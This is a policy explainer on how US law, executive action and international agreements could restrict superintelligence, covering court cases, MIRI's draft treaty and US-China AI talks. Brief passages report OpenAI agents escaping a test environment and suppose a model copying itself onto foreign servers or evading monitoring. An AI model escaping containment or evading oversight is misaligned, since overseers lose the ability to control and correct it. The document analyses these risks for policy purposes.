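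In 2025, President Donald Trump used the act to impose tariffs. He declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then taxed imports from almost every trading partner, relying on the act's power to "regulate" importation. On February 20, 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that the act doesn't authorize tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts, quoted in Lawfare, wrote that a president claiming such a power "must identify clear congressional authorization".

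The holding is fairly narrow. It depended largely on the difference between regulating imports and taxing them, as the law firm Paul, Weiss explains. The act does let presidents prohibit some foreign transactions, so its text would support an order cutting off a model's foreign users better than it supported the tariffs. It would give much less support to an order against domestic AI research.

The case also shows how long an unlawful order can last. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs but paused their decisions during the appeals (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so the government kept collecting them until the Supreme Court ruled, about ten months after Trump announced the broadest ones. A president who believed that a company was weeks away from superintelligence might issue a legally doubtful order and accept losing in court later.

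### Federal contracts

The government has a lot of freedom in what it buys. The administration's 2025 AI plan called for federal agencies to buy only frontier models that reflect "objective truth", according to the law firm Skadden (2025). In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that Pentagon AI contracts allow "any lawful use" of the product. A later memo lets agencies end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policies, according to FEDagent's *President Trump Orders National Security Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption*.

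A president could use the same method for safety by refusing to buy from any company that trained a very large model without permission. But a company could give up the contracts and train the model anyway. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic during the dispute over its restrictions, and Anthropic still released Fable 5 a few months later. Courts might also block the policy. Several blocked Biden's order requiring federal contractors' employees to get Covid vaccines, because they thought the purchasing laws didn't give the president that much control over contractors' workplaces.

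### What has the administration done?

In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI and told officials to undo the measures taken under it. His administration became more cautious in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview proved very good at finding flaws in software. Some officials talked publicly about an "FDA for AI", Tech Policy Press reports. Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

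He signed a weaker version on June 2. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the draft had asked companies to give the government access to some models up to 90 days before release, and that the final order cut this to 30. The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, makes the scheme voluntary. The head of the National Security Agency decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models", and their developers may then share them with the government. The relevant section says it doesn't authorize mandatory licensing, but ten days after he signed the order, the Commerce Department used export law to impose a license requirement on Anthropic's two models.

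Under the order, models qualify based only on their hacking ability. A model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at improving other AI systems might never qualify, though it could matter more for superintelligence.

Officials were testing models informally before the order. Ball and Frazier wrote in May that the leading companies voluntarily gave their models to the Commerce Department's testing center. They expected this to continue because no company would want to be blamed for a wave of cyberattacks after skipping a federal test. That gives a company good reason to share a model it plans to sell, but less reason to share one it plans to use only in its own laboratory.

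On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House promising "four layers of controls and auditing". Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), which means nobody can sue to enforce it. Amodei called it only "a start". The Federal Trade Commission can punish companies for deceiving customers, so it might act against a company that broke a specific public promise, but one page of general commitments may not be specific enough.

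Trump announced a task force on October 4, called the Super Intelligence Force after his preferred name for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include the Federal Trade Commission's chairman and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to Newsday's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its main job is to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI. Creating it gave its members no new legal powers over companies. It plans to consult public interest groups, so advocates can at least ask for a meeting.

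### From "hoax" to "robust regulation"

Trump's tone has changed more than his policy. On September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". Eight days later he told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI but would watch the technology closely, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). In early November he said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported.

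On November 19 Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was almost completely good but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, quotes him as then saying "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Agence France-Presse's report of the same sentence, *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) in Hürriyet Daily News, has him opposing "globalist regulation" instead.

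Whether Trump said "robust" or "globalist" matters because a president who opposes only "globalist" rules could still sign an American law. The White House press pool also heard "robust", but "globalist" would match what he said at the United Nations. In both versions he went on to oppose "anything to control and stifle" the technology, so he would not welcome a ban, but he might not object to a testing law with Republican sponsors. He did not commit in any of these remarks to signing or vetoing a particular bill.

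### Why can a later president undo an order?

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the rest of the executive branch. The next president can cancel it with another order, without asking Congress or giving a reason. Biden signed his AI order on October 30, 2023, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, less than 15 months later. If Trump changed his mind and restricted superintelligence by order, he could lift the restrictions at any time, and the next president could lift them on taking office on January 20, 2029.

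Formal regulations usually last longer, because an agency that wants to repeal one has to propose the change, take public comments and defend its reasons in court. Export rules are an exception, since Congress exempted them from most of those steps. Biden's officials issued a rule in January 2025 that put some model weights under export controls, and Trump's officials announced in May that they were dropping it.

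A statute stays in force until Congress changes it. A hostile president can still decline to enforce it, as Trump did with the TikTok law, but the next president can resume enforcement.

### Would a ban be constitutional?

The Supreme Court has never ruled on a law against developing an AI system, so any answer is partly a prediction, but some of the law the Court would apply is well settled.

Congress would rely on its power to regulate interstate commerce, and a claim that the law exceeded that power would almost certainly fail. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court let Congress ban marijuana that people grew at home for their own medical use, because home growing could affect the national market. A frontier training run uses expensive imported chips, usually to make a product for sale across the country. A company could argue that it was only doing research, but the Court upheld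 the marijuana ban even for growers who weren't selling anything.

Free speech is a more serious problem. In the 1990s the government required a license to publish encryption software online, because foreigners could download it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that his source code was speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful restraint on it. The full court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court decided, so *Bernstein* isn't binding precedent. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, since programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court said the government could regulate what code does if it had a strong enough reason.

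Both cases were about code that people write and read. People don't write or read a model's weights as they do code, so the weights look more like a machine than an essay. Some scholars argue that a company training a model makes editorial choices like a newspaper's, and others disagree. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that some of the choices platforms make when arranging users' posts are protected speech, but several justices doubted that this protection would cover every algorithm.

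A limit on computing power would probably survive in court even if training counts as speech, because it applies regardless of what the model outputs. Courts uphold that kind of law if it serves an important interest and doesn't restrict much more speech than it needs to. The Supreme Court used this test when it upheld the TikTok law, and gave great weight to Congress's judgment about national security. Preventing human extinction is surely an important interest, but the government would have to show that the danger is more than speculative.

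Other parts of a ban would be easier to challenge in court. Judges would probably strike down a rule against publishing research on superintelligence. They might also strike down a literal ban on AI that deceives people, one of the precursors in the Sanders–Casar bill, because officials would have to judge the content of a model's output. Congress would do better to regulate training and access to weights than papers and conversations.

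Companies could also claim that a ban took their property without compensation. They would probably lose a challenge to a pause, since they could still use or sell their chips for other work. An order to destroy a finished model is a harder case. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court let Virginia cut down ornamental cedar trees that carried a disease deadly to apple orchards, without paying for the trees themselves. Destroying a dangerous model is reasonably comparable, though a court might want proof that the particular model was dangerous. If the government took the model for its own use, it would almost certainly have to pay. A company that wins a property claim normally gets money rather than having the law struck down.

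Because the ban carries prison terms, it would also be open to challenge as too vague. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes with a "serious potential risk" of injury, because judges had to guess how risky a typical version of each crime was. An engineer facing 20 years for building a system that "could" disempower humanity would have a good argument along the same lines. That argument would be much harder to make for an engineer who had hidden a training run above a numerical limit.

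### How much can Congress leave to an agency?

Three recent lines of cases affect how Congress could let officials update a ban's limits.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended a 40-year-old practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. If Congress banned "advanced AI" without defining the term, a department that stretched it to cover smaller models could easily lose in court. But the Court said Congress can still authorize an agency to define a term. A bill could therefore say that the department "shall define advanced AI by rule, and may lower the computing threshold as algorithms improve".

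Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it makes a decision of vast economic or political importance. The Court used it in 2022 to limit federal power over carbon emissions from power plants, and in 2023 to strike down Biden's plan to cancel student debt. Roberts also relied on it in the tariff case, but only two other justices joined that part of his opinion. Justice Brett Kavanaugh has argued that it shouldn't apply to national security, and government lawyers would surely say superintelligence is a national security matter.

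The doctrine is a serious obstacle for a president trying to base a ban on old statutes. It's much less of an obstacle for Congress, which can make its intent clear by writing "no person may train a system above this limit without a license." A vague instruction to "manage the risks of AI" wouldn't be enough to authorize a ban.

Congress also can't hand over its lawmaking power completely. It has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, though the Court hasn't struck down a federal law for breaking this rule since 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld, 6 to 3, a system in which the Federal Communications Commission decides how much phone companies must pay to subsidize service for poor and rural customers. The law specified what the money was for and how much was enough. The Court also let a private company help calculate the payments, because the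 commission made the final decision. That's encouraging for bills that rely on private auditors, as long as a public official makes the decisions.

*Touby v. United States* (1991) may be the closest precedent for adding new precursor capabilities to a ban. Congress had let the attorney general temporarily outlaw new drugs to avoid an "imminent hazard to the public safety", and people could go to prison for making them. The Supreme Court upheld this unanimously, partly because the statute listed what the attorney general had to consider. An AI law could likewise list factors to consider, such as a system's ability to copy itself or evade monitoring.

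Courts can still read a definition more narrowly than officials need. In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court threw out a federal ban on bump stocks, which let a rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. Officials adopted the ban after a gunman used the devices in the 2017 Las Vegas massacre, but six justices found that a rifle with a bump stock didn't fit the definition of "machinegun" that Congress had written decades earlier. Only Congress could change the definition, and it hasn't. A fixed technical definition of superintelligence could fail in the same way if companies found a new method of building it.

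Even a law that courts eventually uphold can fail if companies can keep working during the lawsuit. The TikTok law sent all challenges straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, and the case still took more than eight months to get through the Supreme Court. That's enough time for five of the 46-day training runs in the earlier example. Congress could send challenges to a single court, set tight deadlines and keep the pause in force unless a company showed that it was likely to win. But barring companies from suing at all would give judges another reason to strike the law down.

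## Can the US restrict superintelligence without China?

Even a federal ban that survived every lawsuit could leave Chinese laboratories free to keep developing superintelligence. Members of Congress raise this objection more than any other. According to Roll Call, Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that with a moratorium on AI development "we will lose our edge to China", and a week later Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Trump uses the word "superintelligence" for AI in general.

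### The objection at its strongest

The strongest argument against restricting superintelligence without China accepts that it may be dangerous. In 2017 China's government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and its best companies are only months behind the American ones. On this view, if American companies stopped, Chinese companies would build the same thing a little later. A superintelligence might be able to break into any computer network or find the other side's nuclear submarines, and its owner could use it before anyone had time to copy it. Congress would have given that power to an authoritarian government. The restriction wouldn't keep Americans safe either, because a system that escaped from a laboratory in Shenzhen would threaten them as much as one that escaped in San Francisco.

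This argument assumes that China would continue after the United States stopped, that it could catch up, that the leading country would gain a lasting advantage, and that it would stay in control of what it had built. People who want a ban mostly dispute the last assumption. But the safety objection to stopping alone doesn't depend on that assumption, because even if nobody can control a superintelligence, a halt by one country still leaves the other free to build it.

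### Would China continue?

China's leader sounds more willing to accept limits than America's. Before their September 24 summit, Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took to mean without new guardrails. On the day of the summit, Xi Jinping said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Since 2023, China has also required companies to pass a security assessment before offering chatbots to the public, so its government can restrain them when it wants to.

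China would probably carry on after an American halt, at least at first. Xi has not offered to halt anything, and a plan his government published in August 2025 calls for AI agents and similar products to reach most of the economy by 2027. His officials may also understand "human control" as control by the Communist Party. Still, China seems more open to a deal than people who object to restrictions without China usually assume.

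### Could China catch up?

Some of the best support for the objection comes from people who want a halt. Scher and colleagues, the MIRI researchers, estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, found that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

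The administration describes a bigger lead. Trump told the United Nations that America was ahead "by a lot", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in making its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If they are right, the US could pause for a few months and stay ahead, which makes it hard to argue that any delay would let China win.

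The two estimates can both be true, because a company with poor chips can still build good models by using them efficiently and learning from its rivals. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect millions of answers from its models, which the companies could use to train their own models. If American companies paused, Chinese companies would have no newer American models to copy and might slow down. If the US were six months ahead when it paused, China would catch up in six months at its present speed, or in a year at half that speed. The pause that Sanders and Casar propose would last until a new federal department had been set up and issued safety rules, which could easily take more than a year.

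A ban limited to superintelligence would shrink the US lead over China much less than a moratorium on AI development would. American companies could keep improving their models until they came close to the legal limit, and would lose ground to China only after that. Johnson was objecting to a moratorium, and his point is much weaker against a narrow ban.

### How much time do chip controls buy?

Few Chinese companies are buying the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip they can buy with a license. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, that the licensed chips still weren't selling. In November, Bessent described "a paucity of orders" as China tried to build its own supply. On November 16 the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, partly to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in overseas data centers.

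These controls can't prevent a large training run. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as the H100s in the earlier example, so 5,000 of them could finish that run of 8 × 10^24 operations in the same 46 days. The controls do limit how many experiments a company can try, how large its biggest run can be, and how many copies of a model it can operate at once. The limit on copies could matter most if AI takes over AI research, because a country with ten times as many chips could run ten times as many artificial researchers.

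Supporters of a halt argue that chip controls could extend a six-month US lead and give diplomats time to negotiate. But the controls also give China a strong reason to make its own chips. Any later agreement would be easier to check if nearly all advanced chips still came from a few well-known factories, as they do now, so controls might provide another year or two but make inspectors' work harder afterward.

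### Would the winner stay ahead and in control?

A lead in a powerful technology doesn't always last. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years, until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949 with the help of stolen designs. A superintelligence might extend its owner's lead faster than a bomb could, by improving itself or sabotaging rival projects. But spies could steal it more easily, because a finished model fits on a pocket-sized drive.

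There is less reason to expect the winner to stay in control. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister in November that current safety methods have "significant limitations". No reliable proof exists that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment that summer, and they were far weaker than a superintelligence would be.

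The most common reply to the China objection is that nobody wins a race to build something nobody can control. A senator who finds this convincing has no reason to want America to build superintelligence first. One who thinks the chance of losing control is 10% may still prefer an American system to a Chinese one, and many members of Congress are probably closer to this view. Even for a senator who is convinced, the reply is a stronger argument for stopping both countries than for stopping only one.

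### Can the US stop first and negotiate?

Sanders and Casar want the United States to stop first and then seek an agreement. It has tried this with weapons before, and the results were mixed.

In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't either. Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States signed a treaty banning such tests eight weeks later. Each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests from a distance, so neither had to rely on trust.

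President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for other countries to do the same. A 1972 treaty banned them but had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. Limits on AI training could also be broken secretly, since a data center training a forbidden model looks much like one serving customers.

Congress could write a bill that makes a pause conditional, as Kennedy did with his pledge. The pause could start immediately and lapse after six months unless China had stopped too, so the US would lose at most roughly its present lead. Someone would have to judge whether China had complied, and Congress might want to do this itself because a president who disliked the pause could let it lapse.

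### Casar, Amodei and ControlAI

Casar doesn't want to wait for an agreement. He argues that other industries don't set their own limits on risk, which is a good reason to regulate American companies but doesn't address Chinese ones. The bill would leave that problem to the new AI department, which would work with the State Department to seek international bans.

Dario Amodei's condition that a pause be verifiable and global protects Anthropic from having to stop while its rivals continue, but it also gives Beijing a veto over any American pause. In a 2024 essay, he instead preferred that democracies first use chip controls and other means to get well ahead, and then offer other countries a share of the benefits.

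ControlAI, which wants a worldwide ban, takes a position between these two. In its essay on data centers, Leahy and Alfour propose that a country outlaw superintelligence without waiting for others, but delay limits on chips and less advanced models until enough other countries have joined. Under this plan, American companies could keep their lead during the negotiations, but they would also keep getting closer to superintelligence, and safety would depend on officials recognizing the last safe moment to stop.

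| | Stop superintelligence before China agrees? | Pause other advanced AI before China agrees? |
|---|---|---|
| Casar | Yes | Yes |
| ControlAI's essay | Yes | No |
| Amodei | Only as part of a global, verifiable pause | No |

An office that rejects the Sanders–Casar bill because of China might therefore still agree to ask for negotiations. Representative Ro Khanna of California, the top Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, has called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". He is asking for much less than a ban, but inspectors would have to learn many of the skills that a ban would require.

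### How would an international ban become US law?

The president's officials negotiate for the United States. Congress can urge a president to seek a deal, as the Sanders–Casar bill does, but it can't negotiate one itself or make a reluctant president try very hard. Once negotiators agree on a text, the United States can join in three ways.

| Route | Votes needed | What it can do inside the US | Can a later president leave? |
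|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all 100 vote | Usually little until Congress passes a separate law | Yes, in practice |
| Agreement approved by both chambers | A majority in each, and normally 60 senators to end debate | The same bill can contain the ban | Probably, but the ban stays until Congress repeals it |
| Executive agreement | None | Only what existing law already lets the president do | Yes |

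A treaty is the traditional way to limit weapons, and the hardest to get approved. If every Democratic senator voted for one in 2027, it would still need 11 Republican votes. The House wouldn't vote on the treaty, but it would have to help pass a law to enforce it, since no one can be imprisoned under a treaty alone. After the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, Congress took another 18 months to pass the law that made its ban binding on Americans. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a president can't skip this step by ordering a US state to obey a treaty that Congress hasn't put into effect.

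Approval by both chambers would be easier because it would need only four Republican senators if all the Democrats voted for it. The United States joined the North American Free Trade Agreement this way in 1993, and Congress used a similar procedure in 1972 to approve a temporary limit on nuclear missiles. Advocates have good reason to prefer this route, because a single bill could approve the agreement, outlaw superintelligence at home and pay for inspectors. A president who had negotiated the agreement would also presumably sign the bill, so a veto would no longer be an obstacle.

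The president can make an executive agreement alone. It could set up a hotline or an exchange of test results, but it couldn't forbid a company to train a model unless an existing statute allowed that, and probably none does. A later president could also withdraw from it. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement this way in 2016, Donald Trump left it, Joe Biden rejoined and Trump left again. A 1961 law requires a treaty or an act of Congress for any commitment to limit American armaments in a militarily significant way, though lawyers could argue about whether an AI model is an armament.

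A president can withdraw from a treaty too. George W. Bush took the US out of a treaty on missile defenses in 2002, and Trump took it out of one on medium-range missiles in 2019, both without a Senate vote. China's negotiators may therefore want US limits written into statute before they accept any limits on China.

Britain's government can ratify a treaty without winning any vote. It has to put the text before Parliament for 21 sitting days, during which MPs can vote to delay ratification, and it needs an act of Parliament only if the treaty requires a change in British law.

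### MIRI's proposed agreement

Scher and colleagues at MIRI have written a full draft of an international agreement to halt progress toward superintelligence. A council would run it, with the United States and China as its first members and room for other powers later. The two countries would recruit as many others as possible, because the researchers think that if only the two of them halted, someone else would catch up in a couple of years. People could still use today's AI under the agreement.

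The agreement sorts new training runs by size. The last column uses the prices from the earlier example, $2.50 an hour for each H100.

| Operations in the training run | Rule | Approximate cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10^22 | No approval needed | Less than $17,000 |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Officials must approve and monitor it | $17,000 to $1.7 million |
| More than 10^24 | Banned | More than $1.7 million |

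These limits are very low. A university project with a modest grant could need international approval. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, released in 2025 for anyone to download, took about 5 × 10^24 operations to train, and nobody could train a new model on that scale. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because no one knows how much computing power would produce a dangerous system, and setting them too high could be disastrous. Members could change the limits during or after the negotiations.

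A limit on computing power would weaken as algorithms improved, so the agreement would also ban research that leads toward superintelligence or makes cheating easier. Officials would enforce the ban by interviewing researchers and relying on whistleblowers. American courts would probably object to a ban on publishing such research. A treaty wouldn't solve this, because the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that treaties can't override constitutional rights.

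Governments would start verification by finding existing chips, using sales records, compulsory reports, satellite photographs and other open sources, electricity use, spying and short-notice inspections. They would also track new chips from the factory and move existing ones into monitored sites. There, inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models, which would be allowed, or training new ones.

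It would be hard, but not impossible, to hide a project large enough to break the main limit. Eight H100s would need about ten years to do 10^24 operations, so inspectors could ignore machines of that size. A thousand H100s would need about a month. They would use roughly as much electricity as 1,100 American homes, which a government could easily conceal inside a factory. Inspectors would therefore need to know where every chip had gone. They could probably track chips made in Taiwan, but China would also have to open its own chip factories to them.

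Countries that joined would get security guarantees and access to AI for permitted uses. Those that refused could face sanctions, visa bans and a cutoff of chips and chipmaking machines. If a country kept building superintelligence anyway, the members would "disrupt" the project, possibly with a cyberattack or more destructive means. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, wrote in *Time* magazine in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center with an airstrike. An attack on a small country's data center might be survivable, but an attack on one in China or the United States could lead to the kind of war the agreement was partly meant to prevent.

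Scher and colleagues admit to several other costs:

- The world would lose the benefits of better AI, possibly for decades.
- The United States would give up its lead.
- Inspections could expose military and commercial secrets.
- Governments could misuse their new powers over computing, though the researchers think an unrestricted race carries a greater risk of tyranny.
- Technology companies and financial markets would suffer.

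A skeptical senator could add that the council would give Beijing a say in what a laboratory in California may train. Washington would gain the same say over laboratories in China, but that trade may be hard to defend at a town hall. The drafted agreement would also have to last until people know how to build superintelligence safely, and two governments that distrust each other would have to agree on when that had happened.

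The researchers think the plan would work technically if governments adopted it today. They also say the political will doesn't exist and suggest building up to the plan in stages.

### What have Trump and Xi agreed?

Trump and Xi have met three times in 2026. They discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed no agreement on them. On September 20, before Xi's visit to Washington, Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Americans kept chip controls out of the discussion, although those controls are what China most wants to change.

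At the Washington summit, the US and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the separate accounts that the two governments published. The White House called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and claimed that both sides had agreed to use Trump's name for the technology, while the Chinese account called them the AI Dialogue.

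Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments didn't explain what counts as an incident or how much each would tell the other. If a Chinese model copied itself onto American servers, an early call could save days. But Chinese officials might not call if they thought that admitting to the escape would invite blame or reveal a secret project. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit had brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from getting worse.

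On November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. The next session was due by the end of November, but neither government appears to have announced that it took place.

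Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, for about an hour. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed no major military operation should start without a human involved. This goes further than a November 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither side has explained how the new pledge would work, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The pledge also covers only military uses of AI, so it wouldn't stop a company in either country from building a superintelligence. Disputes over chips and export controls remained unsettled, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

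So far the talks have been about managing a race that both countries intend to continue. They could still help advocates, because comparing testing methods would teach American and Chinese officials more about what an inspection could find. The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit of major economies in Miami.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 in 2027 and wants to use it to agree what Prime Minister Andy Burnham calls a Manchester Compact. A press release from the Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), lists four aims:

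- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

The first aim is about loss of control. If governments took it literally, they would have to forbid any system that people couldn't correct or shut down, which might well include superintelligence. But Burnham hasn't proposed a ban, and a government could meet the aim as worded by asking companies to publish a safety plan.

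G20 declarations aren't legally binding, and they normally need every member's agreement. The group adopted AI principles in 2019 with American and Chinese support, but companies in both countries kept racing. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain can lead this effort but needs the support of the United States and China. China may be easier to persuade, given what Xi said in September and Trump's hostility to anything he considers globalist.

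Burnham has offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, which is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the Miami summit. If the standards include a workable test for loss of control, members of Congress could put that test in an American bill without waiting for the G20. As of December 6, the compact was still a proposal.
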